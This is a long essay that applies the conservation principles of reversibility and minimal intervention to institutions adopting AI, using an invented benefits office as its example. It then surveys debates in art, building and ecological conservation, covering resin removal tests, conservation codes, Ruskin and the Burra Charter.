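# Reversibility and minimal intervention as principles for AI-driven institutional change

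## What are the two principles, and why apply them to AI in institutions?

Reversibility and minimal intervention are working principles in the conservation of artworks and historic buildings. A change is reversible if a later decision-maker can return to a position with choices as broad as before it. Minimal intervention means changing only as much as the purpose requires. A restorer who follows both principles will prefer a varnish that a successor can remove, and will leave alone the parts of the picture that do not need treatment. Economists developed a related idea by studying irreversible investments, and have worked out how to calculate what an investor gains by keeping the choice open a little longer.

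Agencies, hospitals, courts and firms now have to decide how quickly to adopt artificial intelligence, how much work to hand over to it and how much of the old way of working to keep. The two principles support taking small steps that can be reversed. A serious objection is that delay can mean losing benefits or suffering harm that earlier action would have prevented, and some opportunities do not last.

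### Institutions, and AI inside them

An institution is a set of people, rules, records, skills and expectations that together perform a function. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Institutions*, an institution that is also an organisation consists at least of roles that people fill, each with tasks and rules for carrying them out. It also has an informal culture of attitudes and values. The roles depend on one another, so a person often can't do one job unless somebody else is doing another.

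This report uses an invented benefits office as its example throughout. The office's caseworkers read claims for financial support, check the evidence, decide who qualifies and answer appeals. Claims arrive faster than the caseworkers can decide them, and a company has offered the office an AI system that could make the decisions instead. Much of what the caseworkers know isn't in any manual, such as which employers send unreliable wage slips or which claimants need a phone call because they never open letters. The office could therefore lose the ability to do the work even if it kept every written procedure.

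Suppose a caseworker asks an AI system to summarise a long medical report, checks the summary against the report, and decides the claim as she always has. She is using AI as a tool. If the system goes down, the office works more slowly that day but otherwise much as before. AI changes the institution itself when it alters how the office decides claims, whom it employs, or what it can still do without AI. Losing the ability to work without AI is the easiest of these changes to miss, because it can happen without anyone deciding on it. After relying on summaries for years, caseworkers may no longer read medical reports well.

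Some scholars think the word "tool" is misleading. In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, the law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2025) argue that AI wears away what people know how to do, cuts short the process by which they reach decisions, and leaves them more cut off from one another. They apply this claim even to AI they consider well used and in line with its design, not only to careless or malicious use. They also use "institution" broadly, for the norms and values of a whole field such as medicine or law, and call hospitals and courts organisations. Using the word for a single hospital or court suits adoption decisions better, since a particular hospital signs the contract. But the broader usage covers damage that a single hospital could help cause and could not repair alone, such as a general loss of trust in doctors. Hartzog and Silbey predict what AI systems will do to institutions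 from how the systems work, and how far their claim holds in a given office depends a good deal on how much of its work the office has handed over.

So far, most American firms have handed little over to AI. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, analysed a nationally representative Census Bureau survey covering November 2025 to January 2026. In it, 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function, or 32% when weighted by employment. Of the firms using AI, 57% did so in three functions or fewer. Two-thirds used it only to assist with tasks, and AI-related job cuts had occurred in 2% of firms. These figures fit the picture of AI as a tool, though a firm can keep its whole staff and still lose skills. Firms that had spread AI across more functions, and invested more in it, were more likely to report employment decreases, but this correlation does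 not establish that wider use caused them.

According to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), 41 US federal agencies listed more than 3,600 uses of AI in 2025, 69% more than the year before. Agencies compile these lists themselves, and clearer reporting rules probably account for part of the growth. Where the stage of a project was known, nearly 60% of uses were still in a pilot or had not yet reached deployment, so agencies still have to decide whether and how to commit to a large share of their projects. Agencies classed 445 uses as "high-impact", meaning that the AI's output is the principal basis for an outcome. For more than 85% of the high-impact uses already deployed, they left out some of the required information on managing risk. The Social Security Administration, the real agency most similar to the invented office, reported 17 uses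 that support service delivery and benefits processing.

### How the principles differ

Conservators' professional codes treat minimal intervention and reversibility as separate principles, though people often mention them together. In its code of ethics, the European Confederation of Conservator-Restorers' Organisations (E.C.C.O., 2003) tells its members in one article to limit treatment to what is necessary, and in the next to use materials and methods that are "as easily and completely reversible as possible". Australia ICOMOS's *The Burra Charter* (2013), a standard for the care of heritage places, also separates them. One article calls for "changing as much as necessary but as little as possible". Another requires reversibility for changes that reduce a place's cultural significance, and an explanatory note allows non-reversible change only as a last resort.

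Minimal intervention concerns how large a change is relative to its purpose, and reversibility concerns whether the change can be undone. The size of a change doesn't determine whether it can be undone. Suppose the AI system in the benefits office begins drafting the decision letter for every claim, while caseworkers still decide the claims and the old letter templates stay on the server. This is a large change that affects everyone who deals with the office, but the director could reverse it within a week. Now suppose a manager spends an afternoon deleting the handwritten notes on closed cases, because the new system cannot read them and they take up storage. This change is small but permanent. If a former claimant appeals and the case depends on what a caseworker wrote at the time, nobody can recover the notes.

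The principles can also conflict. To keep the change reversible, the office may have to run two sets of records and give some caseworkers real claims to decide so that they stay in practice. These arrangements add work and make the reorganisation bigger, so a manager who looked only at the size of the change would cut them. Whether they are necessary depends on whether the purpose is only to decide claims faster or also to avoid becoming dependent on one supplier.

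Minimal intervention still requires a change large enough to achieve its purpose. If claimants are waiting months for money they are owed, a change too small to shorten the wait violates the principle, just as a larger change than necessary would.

### Degrees of irreversibility

Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, noted that any loss is in a sense irreversible because time flows in one direction, so the word is useless until someone defines it. He described two definitions, one based on the value of keeping flexibility for an uncertain future and the other on losses that are different in kind because the thing lost is unique. Both matter to the benefits office. Dismissing its caseworkers would leave it with fewer choices next year. If it wrongly refuses a claim and the claimant loses her home, a later payment with interest does not give her back the home or the months she spent without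 it.

Treating irreversibility as a matter of degree is more useful. *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making* (Verbruggen, 2013) sets out a scale that runs from flexibility through rigidity to preclusion, with irreversibility as the absolute end. A change's place on the scale depends on how long its effects last, how much it costs to revoke, and whether something else can replace what was lost. Whether something counts as a replacement is partly a matter of judgement. If a new team of caseworkers decided claims as well as the old one did, the office would have reversed the change in functional terms, but a claimant who had trusted one particular caseworker for ten years might see it differently.

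For an institution that wants to withdraw an AI system, four measures cover most of this:

- **time**, until the older service, or one as good, is running again;
- **money**, for hiring, training, software and legal fees;
- **risk**, the chance that the attempt to go back fails or makes things worse;
- **harm**, to the people who depend on the service before and during the return.

Together these make up the exit cost, which is the total cost of withdrawing a system and restoring a working alternative, including any harm done along the way. It is easy to confuse with a sunk cost, which the office has already paid and cannot recover. The fee for installing the AI system is sunk. The office cannot get it back by withdrawing the system, so the fee gives the director no reason to stay. The exit cost does give her a reason to stay, because the office would incur it only if it withdrew the system.

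Whether a change can be reversed also depends on who is trying to reverse it. A national agency might recruit and train a new department within a year, while a small county office that let its only two experienced caseworkers go might never replace them. A claimant may also be unable to reverse a change that the office could reverse with a memo.

### When a way back is worth paying for

Maintaining a way back costs money, and it is worth the expense only if the director may learn something that would change her mind while she can still act on it. If she knew for certain that the AI system would always decide claims better than her caseworkers, and at a lower price, she would never use the way back and the money would be wasted. It would also be wasted if she were unsure but no trial, audit or amount of waiting could teach her anything more. She should then choose whatever looks better today,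 because she would never have a reason to change her choice later.

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) describes business investment in similar terms. Firms cannot recover most of what they invest, but they can often delay investing while they learn more about prices, costs and market conditions. This reasoning concerns the value of flexibility and does not cover every objection to permanent harm. If the director knew that a step would cause some claimants to lose their homes, that harm would be a reason against it even without uncertainty, and it should be weighed with the step's other good and bad effects.

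There is a lot of uncertainty about AI, and a lot to learn. The office does not know how often the system will misjudge unusual claims, what the supplier will charge once the old software is gone, or how much better next year's systems will be. But AI is improving quickly, and Brookings warns that a pilot launched today may be obsolete, or overtaken by far more capable systems, before it reaches full scale. An institution can therefore learn a lot about what AI can do by waiting briefly, while the detailed results of its own trial may go out of date. What it learns about its own records and claimants should last longer.

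### The benefits office's choices

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026), an economic model by an author at a venture investment firm, treats deploying, piloting and waiting as three separate choices for a company. In the model, the cost of full deployment is always sunk. A public office can also decide how hard its deployment will be to reverse, so its director has four options.

She can commit fully by signing a long contract, moving every claim to the AI system, dismissing the caseworkers and shutting down the software they used. This brings the largest saving and gives claimants quick decisions if the system works well, but if it works badly, the office has to rebuild its staff and software while claimants wait.

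She can deploy the AI but keep a working fallback in case the office withdraws the system. The system still decides the same claims from the same day. The fallback is usually the older process and enough people who can still run it. Claimants get most of the speed, but the office pays every month to maintain the fallback.

She can run a pilot, a small trial that is meant for learning and that the office can abandon with limited losses. The AI system might propose decisions on one simple type of claim, and a caseworker would check each one. The office learns how the system handles the office's files, but most claimants are no better off yet.

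Or she can wait and watch how other offices get on. This keeps her options open and costs little, but she learns almost nothing about how the system would cope with her own claimants. Because waiting also has consequences, the proper baseline for judging a change may be next year's backlog rather than today's. People in that backlog can fall into debt or lose their homes, and this harm can be as permanent as anything a faulty AI system might do to them.

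The director will be under pressure to act quickly. Three successive US administrations have pushed federal agencies to adopt AI, and Brookings lists a culture of risk aversion among the things that slow them down. Somebody will tell her that there is no time for caution, perhaps because claimants cannot pay this month's rent, or because a supplier's discount ends on Friday. When heritage is in immediate danger, E.C.C.O. requires its member conservators to give all the help they can, whatever their specialism. Its article on emergencies does not specify whether the duties of restraint and reversibility still apply during the emergency. If the danger to her claimants is real, should the director accept a step that cannot be reversed, or look for a faster one that can?

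## How do conservators treat steps that cannot be undone?

Conservators often have to consider treatments that cannot be undone. A wooden statue that is crumbling to powder may need a resin to hold it together, and once the resin has soaked in, nobody can remove all of it. Conservators use such resins anyway, but they judge the treatment by other criteria, such as whether the statue could be treated again if the first treatment failed. They developed these criteria after adopting reversibility as a rule and finding that much of their work didn't fit it.

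### Why reversibility became a rule

For much of the twentieth century, restorers in Italy removed frescoes from damp walls to save them. In one method, strappo, the restorer glues cloth to the painted surface. The glue grips the paint as it dries, and the restorer pulls the cloth away with a thin layer of paint attached. The restorer then mounts the paint on canvas or board and dissolves the glue from the front. This saved some paintings that the damp would have destroyed. But restorers also removed frescoes that could have stayed where they were, and later conservators considered this reckless. A fresco painter works into wet plaster, so the colour is part of the wall. Pulling it off leaves some colour behind, changes the surface texture and separates the picture from its building, and nobody can put it back as it was.

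Barclay, in *Reversibility*, dates conservators' use of the term to the 1960s and describes it as a response to years of unwarranted treatment that had permanently damaged valuable objects. Many restorers who stripped frescoes believed they were using the best method available, so carelessness doesn't explain all of that damage. A conservator today can't be sure which of her own methods will look as bad in fifty years. Even the people who wrote the reversibility rule had this problem. In *Criteria for Treatment*, a close study of reversibility, the American conservator Appelbaum (1987) gives the example of lining, which means attaching a second canvas to the back of a weak one. In the 1960s, wax linings were such an improvement on glue linings that, Appelbaum assumes, nobody drafting the American code of ethics thought they would be hard to reverse. But wax soaks into the canvas, and later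 conservators found that they could not remove all of it.

The rule works best for retouching a painting. The conservator first brushes a thin isolating varnish over the cleaned original to keep the new paint from touching the old. She then fills the missing areas and paints only within them, using pigments in a resin that will still dissolve in a mild solvent decades later. Old oil paint has usually hardened so much that the same solvent does not affect it. If the next conservator dislikes the colour, or finds an early photograph that shows what was there, she can wipe the retouching away with a swab and start again. Restorers once retouched in oil paint, which hardens much as the original did and is far more dangerous to remove.

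Removing an addition safely depends on finding a solvent that dissolves it but not the original material. Acryloid B-72, a clear acrylic resin common in conservation, dissolves easily. But Appelbaum points out that the paint on a modern acrylic emulsion painting may dissolve in the same solvents, in which case no one can remove the resin safely.

### What makes a treatment reversible

By the 1980s, conservators were applying a rule written mainly for paintings to machinery, textiles and whole buildings, and some found that it fit poorly. In *Book Conservation and the Code of Ethics*, Etherington (1985) reported that book conservators, especially those in libraries, had trouble working within a code built around the individual treatment of valuable paintings. Appelbaum thought part of the trouble was that people used "reversible" for any quality they liked in a treatment, and set out to define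 the word more tightly.

Appelbaum argues that only a process can be reversible. Conservators often called the resin B-72 a "reversible material", meaning that it stays soluble, keeps its colour, lasts a long time and doesn't react with its surroundings. A conservator who thinks of the resin this way may assume that any treatment using it can be undone. But although B-72 wipes easily off a glazed plate, it is nearly impossible to remove from a rotten plank. Appelbaum preferred to grade materials by how long they remain useful, using a scale from the conservation scientist Robert Feller. Class A materials, such as B-72, last more than a hundred years, and Class B materials last between twenty and a hundred.

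Appelbaum considers a treatment reversible if a knowledgeable conservator could undo it and still have as wide a choice of treatments as her predecessor had. The object doesn't have to be identical to what it was, which matters because exact return is impossible. In the 1987 conference paper *What Goes Up Must Come Down. . . But Is It Reversible?*, Schniewind, a professor of forestry, began with thermodynamics, where a reversible process is an ideal that no real process achieves. Schniewind then gave the example of a drop of water falling on planed, unfinished wood. The water evaporates and the wood returns to about its old moisture content, but the drop may have carried coloured substances to the surface and left a faint stain, and the wetted grain may have swollen and stayed rough. The only practical way to remove the roughness is to sand it, which takes off more wood.

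Barclay goes further and concludes from the same physics that nothing a conservator does is reversible. He argues that conservators who speak of "degrees of reversibility" are stretching the word. He recommends "removable" for parts and materials that can come off with the least damage, and "retreatable" for treatments that someone can repeat if the problem returns. He and Appelbaum hardly disagree about what happens to objects. Appelbaum accepts that traces of a treatment probably always remain at the molecular level and could interfere with a later chemical analysis, but holds that they make no difference to what the next conservator can do. Barclay's terms are more exact, but Appelbaum's definition has the advantage of focusing on how many choices are left, which is what the next conservator cares about.

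Counting choices also explains how reversibility can come in degrees. For Appelbaum, the degree depends on the time and trouble that reversal takes and on the risk to the object, which tend to rise together because a long job is usually hard on the object. Suppose one conservator mounts a canvas on an open wooden stretcher and another mounts a canvas around a solid board. Both mountings can be undone. If somebody later dents the first painting, a conservator can reach the back of the canvas and treat the dent in place. The same minor repair to the second painting would probably become a major one, because she would have to take the canvas completely off its board.

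### Adding and taking away

Adding something to an object, such as a patch or a coat of varnish, leaves the original material in place, so a later conservator can at least try to remove the addition. If original material is removed and lost, a later conservator can only replace it with something similar, which won't carry the tool marks, pigments or dirt that made the original useful as evidence.

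Appelbaum divides a treatment into six parts: cleaning, taking the object apart, strengthening it from inside, altering its original material, repairing and reassembling it, and making cosmetic additions. Each part has a different standard, and the highest applies to cosmetic additions. A later conservator should be able to remove fillings, retouching and protective coatings without weakening any structural repair.

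Cleaning removes material, so it can't be reversed. Before starting, the conservator has to be sure that the maker did not apply the layer, that it has no importance for the object's historic use, and that no information will be lost with it. The crust on an excavated bronze, for example, may hold evidence of how people used the object or where it lay. The conservator can keep the removed material if it might be worth analysing one day. She can often restore the object's appearance, though, even when the original material is gone.

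This point affected a long-running argument about how thoroughly to clean old paintings. Pigments deteriorate at different rates, so a fully cleaned picture can look unbalanced, and some restorers preferred to leave a thin film of yellowed varnish to harmonise it. Appelbaum thought this unnecessary. The old varnish will keep darkening and become harder to dissolve, so the conservator should remove as much as she safely can, retouch the losses, revarnish, and live with the result for a while. If the colours still look wrong, she can apply a stable tinted varnish, which someone else can remove. This reasoning holds only if the conservator has correctly distinguished the varnish from the artist's own last layers, because a tinted varnish cannot replace original layers removed by mistake.

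Altering original material is just as permanent. Bleaching and structural changes to metal were already controversial in 1987, but Appelbaum noticed that conservators routinely changed the acidity of paper, sanded the backs of canvases and tried to flatten warped panels, and rarely discussed the fact that they could not undo any of it.

A repair that is easy to undo may also fail by accident. If the joint in a mended vase fails, the vase can break in new places, so durability may matter more there than reversibility. Conservators can often undo old repairs only because the glue has weakened with age. Appelbaum did not accept that as a standard for new work, which should be both strong and removable. Sometimes other qualities matter more than strength or reversibility. Paper conservators trust starch paste because it is stable and does not harm paper, although removing a lining attached with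 it can take a long soak in quite hot water.

Consolidation, which strengthens an object from inside, adds material, but like removing material, it is hard to undo. When paint is flaking, a conservator may inject warm gelatin beneath the flakes and lay them flat. The gelatin is then sealed under the paint, where no solvent can reach it. Liquid resin that has soaked into decayed wood or stone is harder to reach the deeper it has gone. Even if the resin is soluble, repeated doses of solvent could do more damage than the original decay, because the object was already weak.

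### Washing the resin out

Two laboratory tests give an idea of how much resin can be removed under the best conditions. In one, Schniewind used Douglas fir that had been in the ground for about 70 years and whose outer layers had been degraded by bacteria. He soaked eight pieces, each two inches long, one inch wide and a quarter of an inch thick, in acetone containing 15% B-72, using a vacuum to help the liquid in. After drying, the pieces had taken up resin equal to 23.6% of the wood's weight on average. The least dense and most decayed piece had taken up 40.4%.

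Schniewind then placed the pieces in a Soxhlet extractor, an apparatus that repeatedly fills a chamber with freshly distilled solvent and drains it. After four days and about 77 fillings, the pieces weighed on average 0.1% less than they had before he treated them. The solvent, acetone, also dissolves substances that occur naturally in wood, and pieces that had never received resin lost 0.61% in the extractor. If all the resin had come out, the treated pieces should have lost about as much. Schniewind attributed the gap of roughly 0.5% to resin still inside them, which is about 2% of the resin that had gone in. He warned that the figure rests on small differences between large and variable measurements. *On the Reversibility of Consolidation Treatments of Deteriorated Wood with Soluble Resins*, his follow-up paper, reports that he washed one set of pieces in acetone before treating them and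 could detect no remaining resin in that set.

The other test came out much worse. C. V. Horie, whose work Appelbaum cites, soaked modern earthenware in a different acrylic resin, polymethyl methacrylate, and washed it with acetone in a Soxhlet extractor for eight hours. About half the resin stayed in the pot. Schniewind ran his extractor twelve times as long, on a different material and resin, so we can't tell from the two results which difference mattered most.

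Neither test describes what would happen to a fragile museum object. Schniewind called Soxhlet extraction practical for only the smallest objects, so he also tried soaking, which a conservator might be able to do. He soaked treated pieces for ten days, changing the solvent every two days. With B-72 in acetone, resin equal to 0.4% of the wood's weight remained when he used a magnetic stirrer, and 1.3% when he left the liquid still. With a polyvinyl butyral resin in ethanol and toluene, 2.9% remained with stirring and 5.7% without. The last figure is about a fifth of the resin originally absorbed, and Schniewind advised against that combination.

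Stirring helps dissolve a resin by carrying away what has already dissolved and exposing the resin underneath, but it also rubs the surface, and a flaking surface can't withstand much rubbing. Appelbaum makes a similar point about time and heat. In the laboratory, a conservator may leave a resin in solvent for several days to dissolve, and gelatin needs warmth, but few works of art can sit in solvent that long or survive the temperatures that would speed up dissolving. A chart that lists a resin as soluble in acetone therefore omits most of what a conservator needs to know to remove it safely.

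Schniewind began his first extraction eleven days after treating the wood, whereas a later conservator might have to remove the resin after sixty years, when both it and the object have changed. His samples were also expendable. After weighing them, he dried them in an oven at 103°C and coated them in hot wax to measure their volume. His results show that the choice of resin and solvent makes a large difference, and that B-72 can be removed almost completely from wood that is sound enough if it can be washed hard, but they don't justify promising that a conservator could remove it from a painted statue of a saint with a hollow leg.

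### Planning for the next treatment

Conservators sometimes have to use a consolidant that they can't remove, so Appelbaum proposed a second test: whether the object can still be treated again after a permanent treatment. Appelbaum called this "re-treatability" and found it often more helpful than reversibility for judging a treatment. A resin strengthens what is left of a decayed object but may not stop the decay, so the object could need another treatment quite soon.

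To judge re-treatability, the conservator has to imagine the first treatment failing. If the wood starts to crumble again in twenty years, a successor will need it to accept either more of the same resin or a different one, with the old resin still in place. A consolidant that hardens into a sealed skin might hold the statue together well but block any later treatment. One that leaves the pores partly open would be just as permanent, but a successor could still treat the wood again. Barclay's "retreatable" is a little narrower than Appelbaum's idea, since it covers treatments that someone can repeat, such as applying a fungicide, while Appelbaum also counts the chance to try something else.

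Re-treatability can make reversal unnecessary. Conservators often support a weak textile by sewing it to a fabric stretched over a frame. Over time the textile may sag and small fragments may work loose. If it is still on its frame, a conservator can add stitches. If somebody has cut the fabric from the frame and wrapped it around a solid board, the conservator has to either sew slowly with a curved needle, which puts a good deal of stress on the textile, or take everything apart. Unpicking is reversible in the ordinary sense, but the thread can grind the old fibres to powder as it comes out, causing the damage that the sewing was meant to prevent.

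The conservator's control over a treatment while she is carrying it out also matters more when the treatment is permanent. She still has some choices until the resin hardens, and she should know beforehand what they are. She should know whether she can wipe up drips, whether she can adjust the gloss if the surface starts to look like plastic, and what she will do if the treatment doesn't go as she expected. She could find out by practising on a similar piece of worthless wood.

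Appelbaum also treats written condition and treatment records as part of re-treatability. Without them, a later conservator who doesn't know which resin is in the statue would have to experiment on it to find out which solvents will soften the resin and which new materials will stick.

Re-treatability is an easier standard to meet than reversibility, and easier to abuse. A conservator can test whether a varnish comes off by trying a small corner. It is much harder to test whether a future conservator will be able to treat a resin-filled statue, and someone who wants to go ahead can nearly always imagine a way to do it. Appelbaum's questions limit this abuse a little, because answering them requires naming a particular future problem and a particular response to it.

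Appelbaum was also firm that neither property makes a treatment good. An easily reversible treatment may damage the object, and an irreversible one may be the best choice in the circumstances. For example, a cautious conservator could put a loose, removable cover over a collapsing basket, and the basket could fall to pieces underneath. Appelbaum thought the most important criterion was possibly whether the treatment fixes what is wrong with the object. But even when it does, the conservator has a responsibility to the people who will look after the object later, because Appelbaum expected every surviving piece to need treatment again.

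### What the codes require

American conservators began writing standards in 1961, in a committee led by Murray Pease of the Metropolitan Museum of Art. According to the American Institute for Conservation's *Core Documents*, members adopted the committee's standards of practice in 1963 and a separate code of ethics in 1967. The code, published in a booklet in 1968, told conservators to be guided by the "principle of reversibility". They were to avoid materials that might become hard to remove without endangering the object, and techniques whose results they could not undo "if that should become desirable". Barclay suspects that the code's quotation marks around the phrase "principle of reversibility" showed unease about the principle even then.

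The wording was less strict than many conservators remembered. Conservators were to "endeavor" to apply the principle, and an Australian code of the time called reversibility "a goal to strive for". Schniewind noticed that conservators in conversation tended to treat it as an absolute command, which would have forbidden cleaning.

In 1994 the American institute's members approved a new code that moved closer to Appelbaum's view. It requires methods that, as far as anyone currently knows, do not harm the object or its future examination, scientific investigation, treatment or function. One of the accompanying guidelines states that conservators will rarely be the last to care for an object, and another calls for weighing a material's advantages against its effects on later work. The new code dropped the general principle of reversibility. The word "reversible" survives only in the guideline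 on compensation for loss, which requires fillings and retouching to be reversible and detectable by common methods of examination. The strict rule therefore now applies only to work where conservators can usually follow it. Appelbaum had joined the ethics committee as a corresponding member in 1989, although a newly appointed committee wrote the final text.

The February 2025 draft revision of the American Institute for Conservation's *Code of Ethics and Guidelines for Practice* (2025) goes further in the same direction. It calls for methods and materials that "support" future examination, investigation, treatment, function, access and physical integrity. Even its guidance on interventions does not use the word "reversible", and instead calls for changes to be identifiable by others where possible. The glossary defines neither reversibility nor re-treatability. The draft also accepts that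 using an object may change it, and it still allows for emergencies in which strict adherence may be impossible.

The American Institute for Conservation's *Rationale for Changes to the AIC Code of Ethics*, written by the task force that wrote the draft, describes a shift in priority from the object to the people and cultures that give it meaning. It does not discuss reversibility. A conservator can check whether retouching dissolves, but "support future treatment" could mean anything from a removable varnish to a well-documented permanent resin. Without a definition of that phrase, two conservators could read the same article and reach opposite decisions about the same statue.

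Members of the American Institute for Conservation do not appear to have adopted the draft. The task force presented its work at the institute's annual meeting in May 2025, but the *Code of Ethics and Guidelines for Practice* on the institute's website was still the 1994 text in August 2026. Any amendment needs the support of two-thirds of the eligible members who vote.

The Burra Charter has a firmer rule on reversibility for changes that reduce a place's cultural significance, meaning its aesthetic, historic, scientific, social or spiritual value. In article 15.2, Australia ICOMOS asks people to keep such changes reversible and to reverse them when circumstances permit. The explanatory note adds that people should regard a reversible change as temporary. The American codes impose no duty to reverse changes, so a conservator who uses a removable varnish does not have to remove it. The Charter's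 rule addresses the usual reason temporary changes become permanent, which is that nobody gets round to removing them.

According to the same note, even an irreversible change made as a last resort should not prevent future conservation action. This is very close to re-treatability. Suppose the owners of an old courthouse need to let wheelchair users reach the upper floor. They could bolt a free-standing lift to the outside wall, and under article 15.2 they would have to remove it once a less damaging route became available. They could cut a shaft through the carved staircase only if nothing else worked. They would still need to cut it so that a later conservator could repair what remained. Another article would require them to put the removed carvings back if circumstances allowed, so they would need to label the pieces and keep them dry.

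## How little should a conservator do?

The owners of the old courthouse also have to decide how much to restore. They could patch the roof and leave the weathered carvings alone, or they could recarve every missing face. Nineteenth-century architects and critics disagreed bitterly about this choice, and the rule of minimal intervention comes mainly from those who wanted to do less.

### Completing a building or propping it up

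In *Restauration*, the French architect Viollet-le-Duc defined restoring a building as returning it to a complete state that may never have existed. An 1875 English translation, *On Restoration*, made the idea sound stranger by calling this state "a condition of completeness which could never have existed at any given time". He worked this way at Notre-Dame in Paris, where he restored the lost spire and reinvented statues to replace those destroyed in the Revolution (Gaussuin 2024, *Viollet-le-Duc, an inspired vision of restoration*). He also warned that a restorer who replaces a later repair with the supposed original form may destroy the evidence of why somebody made the repair.

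The English critic Ruskin, in *On Restoration*, called restoration "a Lie from beginning to end". He argued that if weather has worn half an inch off a carved surface, the carver's finish went with it, and a mason who recuts the stone has to guess at it. He also thought the living had no right to touch old buildings, which belonged partly to the people who built them and partly to everyone still to come. He wanted owners to look after a building constantly, binding it with iron where it came loose and propping it with timber where it sagged, however ugly the result. "Better a crutch than a lost limb," he wrote. When the building could no longer be saved, he thought they should let it go openly.

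William Morris took up the cause in 1877 with a new campaigning society. In the *Manifesto of the Society for the Protection of Ancient Buildings (SPAB)*, he asked owners to "stave off decay by daily care" and to mend leaky roofs with repairs that nobody could mistake for old work. If a building no longer suited its use, they should leave it as it was and put up another. By 1879, people had begun to think that the Society did not care whether old buildings stayed standing. In *Aims of SPAB*, a letter to a trade paper that year, Morris passed on the committee's "most emphatic denial". He wrote that getting owners to carry out structural repairs in time was one of the Society's main aims, and complained that they wasted the money on ruining interiors instead.

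### Necessary for what?

A congress of architects and specialists in historic buildings adopted the Venice Charter in 1964. The charter required restorers to stop where guesswork begins and to respect what every period had added to a building. On archaeological sites, as Stanley-Price (2009) explains in *The reconstruction of ruins*, it allowed people to fit fallen pieces back together but ruled out all other reconstruction. It limited new material to the minimum needed to conserve the monument and restore its form, and did not mention reversibility.

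Cesare Brandi, the art historian who ran Italy's central restoration institute from 1939 to 1961, had a similar influence on the treatment of paintings. He thought a repair should be recognisable, and that a restorer filling a gap should never add her own interpretation. Restorers at the institute filled gaps with fine vertical lines of colour that blend in from a distance but are visible up close.

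Australia ICOMOS's version of the rule, article 3.1 of the Burra Charter, is to do as much as necessary and as little as possible. Nobody can apply it without first stating a purpose. Suppose a medieval church bell has cracked. If the parish wants to hear it ring again, a welder has to heat the bell and fill the crack with new metal. If historians want to study how the founder cast it, the heat could alter the metal they hope to examine, so the smallest sufficient treatment is to take the bell down and keep it dry. Both groups can claim to be following the rule.

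The Burra Charter addresses this by setting the order of work. Under article 6, people first establish what makes a place significant, then write a policy for it, and only then decide what to do. Article 15 ties the amount of change to that significance, so a place may need no treatment or quite a lot. But article 5 warns against "unwarranted emphasis on any one value", so the parish and the historians would still have to resolve their disagreement. Stanley-Price found no textbook rule for how far restoration should go.

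When nobody states the purpose of an intervention in advance, people can supply one afterwards. The conservator Mehra set eight requirements for lining a painting. Andersen points out in *Mehra's Eight Requirements for Linings, Revisited* that Mehra left some concepts undefined, so conservators could use them to justify many different actions. Andersen would rather conservators analysed the risks of each treatment.

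Even people who agree on the purpose may disagree about which treatment is smaller. Winfried Heiber, who taught conservation in Dresden, developed a way of mending a torn canvas thread by thread, which avoids lining the whole painting. Proctor, a conservator in private practice, recalls in *Targeted Strategies for Structural Treatments* that Heiber rejected the term "minimal intervention", though many conservators see his method as a model of it. Lining the painting, then filling and retouching the tear, could count as less of an intervention than handling every thread. Heiber mended tears anyway to keep the painting's nature intact. He compared a lined painting to a Ming vase filled with cement, which would be almost impossible to break but terribly damaged as a vase. Proctor prefers "targeted intervention", a term that at least requires people to say what the target is.

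### Is a small repair a neutral one?

The conservator Villers argued in 2004 that minimal intervention was not a useful idea in the structural treatment of canvas paintings. A conservator who calls a treatment minimal makes it sound objective, as though she had made no decision about what the painting is or which part of its past matters. Villers thought this discouraged people from examining the decision. A conservator who uses the term also assumes that a painting has a single, undisputed history.

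In *Contemporary Theory of Conservation*, Muñoz Viñas treats conservation as a means of maintaining the meanings that people find in an object. If that is right, a conservator can't judge the size of an intervention by how much material it adds or removes. Cleaning the soot from an image of a saint would remove very little material, but to people who have lit candles beneath it all their lives, it might be the largest change anyone could make. Muñoz Viñas has also remarked that the only authentic state of an object is its present one, so a restorer has no more authentic state to return it to.

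Sweetnam and Henderson (2021), in *Disruptive Conservation*, take the attack on neutrality furthest. Their idea began with a broken Roman pot from Caerwent in Wales, which was to be rebuilt and its gaps filled in an off-white within the tonal range of the clay. One of the two objected that this would erase the conservation work, and they began asking why the fill should not be hot pink. They want conservators to defend their usual choices, though not to put a pink patch on every pot. They believe that unexamined "neutral" repairs protect the status quo in museums, including the parts of it that rest on colonial violence. As an example of an object whose damage is part of its story, they describe a painting of Martin Luther King Jr. and three baseball players that broke in transit to the Negro Leagues Baseball Museum. The museum reframed it with the two pieces several inches apart.

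A pink fill and an off-white fill can contain the same amount of plaster, so the rule of changing as little as possible gives no reason to prefer either. Sweetnam and Henderson are right that somebody has to choose, but their claim that the off-white fill deceives people is harder to accept. By a common rule of thumb, a repair should be unobtrusive from six feet and detectable from six inches. A label can explain the rest, though visitors can't always get within six inches of a pot in a glass case. Everyone would notice a pink repair immediately, but some visitors might remember it better than the pot.

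### Leaving nature alone

People who restore damaged rivers, forests and grasslands argue over a similar rule. Many environmentalists presume that it is better not to interfere with nature, and that anyone who wants to intervene must justify it. In *Does conservation need an exit strategy?*, Gray and Curry argue for minimal management. They suggest that conservationists protect threatened species in the short term, but also plan how to withdraw so that evolution can carry on without them.

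Supporters of the presumption often point to projects that failed or backfired, such as campaigns against an invasive species that harmed the native animals they were supposed to protect. In 2024 the philosopher Kovaka argued that even if such failures were typical, they would not justify preferring a smaller intervention to a larger one. That preference would be justified only if interventions also failed more often, or became harder to predict, the more they interfered. Nobody has tested this, because nobody has settled how to measure interference. For example, a manager with too many deer can bring back wolves or organise a cull. The wolves might change the landscape more, but people would have to repeat the cull every year.

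Kovaka also disputed that interventions usually fail. The broadest evidence comes from Langhammer and colleagues, who pooled 186 studies covering 665 trials that compared an intervention with what happened, or would have happened, without it. Overall, conservation improved the state of biodiversity or at least slowed its decline, though in 21% of cases the result was worse than doing nothing. Novak and colleagues examined recorded relocations of more than a thousand endangered species in the United States and found only one relocation with damaging side effects on record. But Pearson and colleagues, who looked at introductions and eradications of whole species, found unintended effects in more than a third of cases, though not all of these were harmful. In a 2018 comparison of 400 damaged ecosystems, Jones and colleagues found that the ones people left alone recovered about as far and as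 fast as the ones people helped. This may not be a good argument for leaving ecosystems alone, because managers probably step in at the sites least likely to recover by themselves.

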